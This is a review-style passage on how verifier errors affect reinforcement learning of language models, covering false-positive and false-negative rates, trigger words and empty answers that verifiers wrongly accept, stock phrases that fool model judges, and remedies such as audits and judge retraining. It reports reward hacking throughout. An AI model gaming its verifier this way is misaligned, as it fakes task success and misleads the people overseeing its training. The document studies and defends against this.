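GRPO, the algorithm behind OpenFC, compares each answer's reward with the average of its group. If a share *c* of the group is correct, the average reward is ρ⁺ + *cJ*. A correct answer therefore beats the average by

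(1 − ρ⁻) − (ρ⁺ + *cJ*) = (1 − *c*)*J*,

and a wrong one falls below it by *cJ*. The false-positive rate cancels except for its effect on *J*, which scales the whole learning signal. (GRPO's division by the standard deviation adds a further factor.)

The error rates that Cai and colleagues measured on MATH-500 give these values:

| Verifier | False positives | False negatives | *J* | Lead of a correct answer when half the group is correct |
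|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0% | 0% | 1 | 0.500 |
| Rule-based checker | 0% | 10.4% | 0.896 | 0.448 |
| Language model as judge | 33.6% | 16.2% | 0.502 | 0.251 |

The rule therefore gives a signal about 1.8 times as strong as the judge's. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) predict in *Rate or Fate?* that random errors slow learning when *J* is positive, with the speed of learning proportional to *J*. They predict that the model drifts when *J* is 0 and learns to give wrong answers when *J* is negative.

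Experiments partly agree. *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit* (Lv, Xie and colleagues, 2025), as described by Gupta and Joshi, reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions. That makes *J* = 1 − 0.4 − 0.4 = 0.2, and Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.82% to 72.02% on MATH-500, compared with 75.85% without the reversals. With half the rewards reversed, *J* is 0 and the model failed to learn. However, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of the rewards were reversed, which leaves *J* at 0.4. Random errors can also lower the final accuracy if training has a fixed length or a penalty keeps the model close to its starting point.

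Two verifiers with the same *J* can also affect the trained model differently. In Rad and colleagues' coding experiments at *J* = 0.3, the model scored 16.0 when most verifier errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives. It scored 20.8 with a clean reward.

A model's benchmark score can rise even when the reward carries no information. *Spurious Rewards* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on random rewards, for which *J* is 0, and its MATH-500 accuracy rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Models from other families gained little or got worse. One possible explanation is that Qwen's training data included the benchmark. Given the first 60% of each problem's text, Qwen could complete 54.6% of the problems, while Llama-3.1-8B could complete 3.8%. The cause is still in dispute. But 44 of the 46 training studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey use a Qwen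 model, so some of the evidence that noisy verifiers are harmless may come from models that needed little correct feedback to improve.

### Errors that a model can trigger

*J* weights all errors of the same kind equally, but a model can learn to cause only some of them. An error is *random* if its probability depends only on whether the answer is correct. An error is *exploitable* if some feature of a wrong answer makes the verifier accept it, and the model produces that feature often enough for training to reinforce it.

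Suppose a verifier's only fault is to accept any answer that contains a certain word, and 1% of the model's wrong answers contain it. Then *J* is 0.99, which is almost perfect. But every answer with the word gets the full reward, so training will make the word more common in wrong answers, and *J* will fall.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of training a model against its verifier in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, using arithmetic problems and planted errors. Gupta and Joshi report that a model trained with a correct verifier reached 85.6% accuracy. When the verifier also accepted wrong answers containing a chosen word, accuracy was 0.6%. When it accepted wrong answers with a chosen opening, accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. The model did not exploit a trigger that got wrong answers accepted only half the time.

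The damage tracked the product of the trigger's advantage in reward and how often the model used it at the start. Suppose the verifier accepts 60% of a model's ordinary answers. A trigger that always works has an advantage of 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, so training reinforces it, while one that works half the time has an advantage of 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1, so training discourages it. A weaker model, whose ordinary answers pass only 30% of the time, would gain reward from either trigger.

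A model can also change its behaviour to avoid false negatives. One model switched to Chinese when the checker rejected answers in English. This was odd but fairly harmless, because the model still had to solve the problem to earn the reward.

### More accurate verifiers, worse rewards

The planted errors show that this effect is possible. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) looked for it in verifiers that people use. They took 1,000 questions from each of four mathematics datasets and collected two model answers to each question. GPT-4o labelled the 8,000 answers by comparing them with the answer key, and its labels agreed closely with two people's labels on a sample of 1,000 (Cohen's kappa 0.93).

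The table shows how often three rule-based checkers accepted correct answers from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, the strongest model in the test.

| Checker | MATH | DeepScaleR | ORZ-Math | Skywork-OR1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VERL | 92% | 86% | 89% | 78% | 86% |
| Qwen-Math | 95% | 94% | 94% | 86% | 92% |
| Math-Verify | 95% | 94% | 95% | 88% | 93% |

Nearly all the answers the rule-based checkers accepted were correct. VERL, which mainly compares strings, rejected 14% of correct answers on average, and the other two checkers rejected about half as many. The paper's introduction gives VERL's 14% as the figure for rule-based checkers in general. The checkers rejected more correct answers from strong models than from weak ones, partly because strong models solve problems whose answers are harder to parse.

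Huang and colleagues then built a hybrid in which Math-Verify checks each answer first and a small language model rechecks the ones it rejects. In static tests, the hybrid accepted about 3 percentage points more of the correct answers than Math-Verify alone, and on three of the four datasets, over 98% of the answers it accepted were still correct. After training on DeepScaleR, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 57.3% on six mathematics benchmarks with the hybrid as its reward and 55.0% with Math-Verify alone, though training with the hybrid took 25.7% longer.

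The small model was then fine-tuned on 20,000 examples of good verdicts. Among answers that Math-Verify had rejected, it now accepted 62% of the correct ones, up from 49%, and 73% of the answers it accepted were correct, up from 68%. Despite these improvements, it worked less well as a reward than it had before fine-tuning.

At each checkpoint, GPT-4o scored a sample of answers as a reference. For about 450 training steps, the reward from the fine-tuned verifier stayed close to this reference. Then the training reward rose sharply while the reference reward fell steeply, and accuracy on the benchmarks collapsed. The model had learned to submit empty or meaningless answers that the verifier accepted.

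The same thing happened on two other datasets. In the table, each score is the best that a run reached before any collapse.

| Training data and test | Rule alone | Hybrid without the fine-tuned verifier | Hybrid with the fine-tuned verifier | Reward left the reference at about |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR; six mathematics benchmarks | 55.0% | 57.3% | 55.6% | Step 450 |
| Skywork-OR1; same benchmarks | 58.7% | 60.6% | 55.5% | Step 400 |
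| WebInstruct-Verified; science questions | 41.4% | 45.0% | 35.9% | Step 200 |

On the science questions, the model trained with the fine-tuned verifier did slightly worse than the untrained model, which scored 36.4%. GPT-4o's reference labels could be wrong, since GPT-4o is also a model judge and people had checked its labels only on ordinary answers. But errors in them can't explain the collapse, because the benchmark scores fell too.

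Fine-tuning doesn't fully explain the difference either, because the better hybrids in the last two rows used another verifier that its makers had trained for the job. Huang and colleagues instead point to how a verifier reaches its verdict. They tried 13 kinds of worthless answer on many verifiers. Those that write out their reasoning before the verdict were easy to fool. At worst, one model accepted one kind of worthless answer in 77.9% of cases. Two versions of xVerify, which gives a verdict directly, accepted such answers at most about 1% of the time in the main tests. In a training run with xVerify, the training reward stayed within 0.004 of the reference. That is promising, though it is one run with one small model.

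The small verifier model accepted many worthless answers even before fine-tuning, yet the training run that used it showed no hacking. Huang and colleagues suspect that the model in training wasn't strong enough to find the weakness. If so, a training run without hacking doesn't show that a verifier is safe to use with a stronger model.

### How often model judges err

A judge's error rate depends heavily on which model wrote the answers. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, a judge working without an answer key accepted 32% of wrong answers from weak models and 83% of those from strong ones. The study didn't train a model against the judge, but such training would make the model's answers more like those of the strong models.

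Judges usually lean towards accepting, but AceMath-7B-RM, a model that scores mathematics answers, is an exception. In one test it accepted only 2.0% of incorrect answers but rejected 39.2% of correct ones. Its *J* of 0.588 is close to the MATH-500 judge's 0.502, but nearly all its errors are rejections of correct answers, which are safer than acceptances of incorrect ones.

Deliberate attacks produce much higher rates of false acceptance. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) tested judges with stock phrases and symbols that contained no answer. On average, Llama-3-70B accepted 80.6% of these, GPT-4o 14.6% and OpenAI's o1 6.0%. All three models are old. Larger judges were not reliably safer. A model trained against a susceptible judge ended up producing the same short phrase in 94.26% of its outputs.

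Adding judges helps less than it seems to. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine leading models made such similar mistakes that their votes carried about as much information as two independent votes.

### Verifiers that accept too much or too little

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) examines which of these judges' opposite leanings does more harm, using a task in which a program can compute the true reward exactly. Written rules decide whether a software agent may take an action, based on ten features such as the tool and the agent's role. There are only 124,416 possible situations, so the program can work out which features determine each decision. A language model must explain decisions by citing the features that mattered.

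The true reward combines precision *P*, the share of cited features that matter, with recall *R*, the share of a sufficient set of reasons that the model cites:

*F*₁ = 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*).

If three features determine a decision and the model cites eight, including those three, then the explanation's precision is 3/8, its recall is 1 and its *F*₁ is about 0.55. A flawed verifier that checks only whether the cited features are enough to determine the decision gives this explanation the maximum score.

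With the exact reward, training raised the model's true score from 0.731 to an average of 0.871. With the flawed verifier, one run ended with a measured reward of 0.940 but a true score of 0.667, because the model had learned to cite more features. A verifier that checked only the decision, not the reasons, gave nearly every answer full reward from the start, so 137 of 150 training steps had no differences in reward to learn from.

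Arunkumar and colleagues summarise the harm with the formula

damage ≈ β · *s* · *u*,

where *s* is the chance that the verifier prefers the worse of two explanations and *u* is the share of training steps with a learning signal. They estimated β at 1.81 for verifiers that score explanations too high and 0.77 for those that score them too low. With *s* = 0.2 and *u* = 0.5, the predicted damage is 0.18 for a verifier that scores too high and 0.08 for one that scores too low.

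The ratio of the two slopes is about 2.3. A replication with different software gave a ratio of 3.2, with an interval from 1.0 to 10.5, which supports the direction of the effect but leaves its size uncertain. The flawed verifier also did much less damage in the replication, 0.017 to 0.096 compared with 0.218 originally, and the researchers could not find out why. In a study of school mathematics that they cite, random false negatives did more harm than random false positives, so the evidence on random errors is mixed. When a model can trigger the errors, accepting too much looks clearly worse, because training can reinforce behavior that is wrongly accepted but not behavior that is wrongly rejected.

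### The same mistake on many problems

Verifiers with equally many false positives can still differ in how those errors are spread. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, start from a known result about an idealised form of training, which maximises the reward minus a penalty for moving away from the original model. If π₀(*y*) is the original probability of answer *y*, *r*(*y*) its reward and β the strength of the penalty, the best possible model is

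π(*y*) ∝ π₀(*y*) · e^(*r*(*y*)/β).

Every accepted answer has *r* = 1, so training raises the probability of all accepted answers to a problem by the same factor. If a correct accepted answer was 40 times as likely as a wrong one before training, it still is afterwards. Idealised training therefore can't increase hacking's share of the accepted answers to any problem.

Real training takes many small steps, and all the problems share one set of weights. A step that rewards a wrong answer to one problem can make the same answer more likely on others. Problems where the verifier rejects that answer push it back down. In a simplified version of the analysis, a wrong answer that the verifier accepts on a share *u* of problems becomes more likely when

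*u* > *V*,

where *V* is the model's current rate of acceptance. If the verifier accepts the wrong answer on 30% of problems, training can favour it while the model passes 20% of the time and work against it once the model passes 60%. The number of different errors the verifier makes doesn't appear in the condition.

Li and colleagues trained a tiny network of 101,706 parameters on 64 multiplication problems. The verifier accepted one wrong answer for each problem, and they varied how many problems shared the same wrong answer. Before training, about 12.8% of accepted answers were wrong. When each problem had its own wrong answer, training cut this to 2.5%. When all 64 shared one, the average rose to 16.0%, though one of the ten runs accounts for much of that. At a higher learning rate, sharing led to more hacking in all ten runs. Giving each problem its own copy of the network removed the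 effect of sharing.

This matters for deciding which errors to fix first. In another test, one repair removed an error shared by every problem, and another removed the same number of scattered errors. True accuracy was 98.7% after the first repair and 90.9% after the second, and the gap grew to 38 percentage points at the higher learning rate. The verifier's own reward was at least 0.973 in every case, so nobody could have told from the reward which repair was better. The researchers planted the errors and used a very small network, so for language models this result is only a hypothesis.

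### What the training record can't reveal

Moya and colleagues prove that training logs alone, however complete, can't guarantee that hacking will be detected. Two cases can have the same verifier and the same starting model, with every accepted answer correct in one case and some wrong in the other. Training uses only the verdicts, which are identical in both cases, so the logs follow the same distribution. An alarm based on these logs that goes off 90% of the time when there is hacking must also go off 90% of the time when there is none.

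Knowing that some accepted answers are wrong doesn't solve the problem, because the logs don't show which ones are wrong. A method that relies on the logs might make one group of accepted answers rarer and another more common, which helps if the first group is wrong but does harm if the second is.

The proof assumes that the verdicts are the only source of information about which answers are correct. In practice, a developer who reads the logs and finds many empty answers knows that something is wrong, but only by checking the answers against another standard. The theorem rules out a general guarantee, but developers can still use warning signs to catch hacking that looks strange to a person. They are less likely to catch wrong answers that look good.

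### Rewards for factual text

Factual writing rarely has an answer key, so the reward has to come from retrieved documents. An obvious choice is precision, the share of an answer's claims that the documents support. But a model can raise precision without correcting any errors, either by adding trivial truths or by leaving out everything specific. For example, if an answer has three true claims and one false one, adding four trivial truths raises its precision from 3/4 to 7/8.

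Meta's *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) combines a reward for precision with rewards for detail and relevance to the question. The detail reward discourages answers that say very little, and the relevance reward discourages padding. The designer still has to decide how to weight the three, because a gain in detail can offset a loss in precision.

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) uses an all-or-nothing reward instead. A program retrieves passages from stored web pages, and a language model looks for contradictions between the passages and the whole answer. The reward is 0 if it finds any and 1 if it finds none. Padding the answer doesn't help, because the false claim in the example still brings the reward to 0.

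They trained Qwen3-8B with this reward and, for comparison, with VeriScore, which measures the share of supported claims. Lower values are better in the first five rows of the table.

| | Before training | VeriScore reward | All-or-nothing reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claims in biographies | 76.2% | 51.7% | 45.8% |
| False claims in WildHallucination answers | 47.6% | 29.5% | 29.2% |
| Average of these two | 61.9% | 40.6% | 37.5% |
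| Wrong short answers, PopQA | 71.2% | 43.6% | 26.8% |
| Wrong short answers, GPQA | 50.0% | 41.1% | 28.3% |
| AlpacaEval (quality of general answers) | 54.7% | 42.2% | 53.9% |
| Average of ten general benchmarks | 61.6% | 59.6% | 62.2% |

The paper's introduction reports that false claims in long answers fell from 76.2% to 45.8%, which covers biographies alone. Its results section reports a fall from 61.9% to 37.5%, which is the average of the two long-form tests. The abstract's "44.4% and 21.7% fewer incorrect answers" are drops in percentage points. Relative to the starting figures, wrong answers fell by 62% and 43%.

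On long answers the two rewards reduced false claims by similar amounts, and on WildHallucination they were nearly equal. They differed more in their effect on general quality, as training with VeriScore lowered the model's AlpacaEval score by 12.5 points. The description of this comparison mentions no reward for detail or relevance, so the result is evidence against rewarding precision alone, not against Meta's combined reward.

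All-or-nothing scoring also favours short answers. If each claim is independently true 95% of the time, an answer with 10 claims is error-free 60% of the time, and one with 30 claims only 21% of the time. The trained model's biographies shrank from an average of 30.0 claims to 13.6, but nearly everything it dropped was false, and the average number of correct claims only fell from 8.8 to 8.6.

"I don't know" contradicts nothing, so it always gets the full reward. OpenFC, by contrast, rewarded "not enough information" only when it matched a label. After training, the model declined to answer 55.2% of PopQA questions. It was right on 40.2% of those it answered, up from 22.3%, but the share of all the questions it answered correctly fell slightly, from 20% to about 18%.

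If only the reward counted, the best policy would be to make no claims at all. The penalty for moving away from the original model prevents this. When Chen and colleagues set the penalty too low in a separate test, the model wrote short, uninformative answers. They also stopped training if any general benchmark fell by more than 10%, so the good general scores are partly a result of that rule. VeriScore's drop on AlpacaEval was 23%, which suggests that they didn't apply the same rule to the comparison.

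A false claim that the passages don't mention earns the full reward too. However, the tests in the table used different models and counted a claim in a long answer as correct only if evidence supported it, so lenient scoring alone doesn't explain the improvement.

### Remedies

If a verifier's errors are random and their rates are known, a formula can correct the reward. Replace the verifier's reward *r* with

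(*r* − ρ⁺)/*J*.

For the MATH-500 judge, the corrected reward is (1 − 0.336)/0.502 = 1.32 for an acceptance and −0.336/0.502 = −0.67 for a rejection. A correct answer receives 0.838 × 1.32 − 0.162 × 0.67, or 1 on average, and a wrong one receives 0. The correction makes individual rewards noisier as *J* shrinks. Gupta and Joshi report gains of 1.2 to 2.8 points from corrections of this kind with real verifiers in one study and up to 6.7 in another. Neither study tested these corrections against errors that a model can trigger, where the false-positive rate changes as the model learns.

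A hybrid accepts any answer that either of its parts accepts, which reduces false negatives but can add false positives. If the rule-based checker and the judge from MATH-500 made independent errors, together they would wrongly reject only 0.104 × 0.162 = 1.7% of correct answers, but they would wrongly accept 33.6% of wrong ones. *J* would be 0.647, compared with 0.896 for the rule alone. A hybrid is therefore better only if its judge is strict, or if the rule rejects so many correct answers that recovering them outweighs the added false positives, as may be the case in general science. Huang and colleagues recommend using rules alone where they work well, and a judge that gives its verdict directly where they don't.

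Arunkumar and colleagues audit a verifier before training by giving it pairs of explanations of known quality and counting how often it prefers the worse one. This takes little compute because it requires no training run. In their experiments, a model judge that passed the audit did no measurable harm when used as the reward. But the audit only covers the kinds of bad answer that its designers include, and it needs true scores, which few tasks have.

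Audits during training provide outside information that the logs lack. Moya and colleagues use them to correct each update. A trusted check labels some of the accepted answers, and the correction lowers the probability of those found wrong. The part of the correction that would change the acceptance rate is removed, so as wrong accepted answers become rarer, correct ones become more common.

The experiment used a small language model that had to replace digits according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint that was right about those two and wrong about the rest. After ordinary training, the verifier accepted 99.4% of answers, but only 2.2% were correct. Training with audits of a quarter of the accepted answers raised the share of correct answers to 95.2%. The improvement was large, but the task made hacking very easy to learn and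 to recognise, the audits never made a mistake, and the verifier never rejected a correct answer.

Occasional use of a trusted verifier may not be enough against a strong trigger. In Egashira and colleagues' experiments, using a trusted verifier every ten steps meant that runs that would otherwise have plateaued were only delayed. Preventing a collapse required using it every two steps, and even then the model kept producing the trigger.

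Another option is to retrain the verifier on the wrong answers it has accepted. In *AdvJudge-Zero* (2025), Li, Wu and Liu searched for inputs that fooled a judge and trained it to reject them. According to Gupta and Joshi, this cut the average number of false positives during reinforcement learning from 655 to 42 and prevented all eight collapses that false positives had caused. But a new search found inputs that the retrained judges still accepted 8.75% to 31% of the time. Each round of retraining fixes known weaknesses, but the model may then learn to exploit others. Only seven of the 58 studies in the survey tested any defence against exploitable errors during training, each on a single task or a few models.
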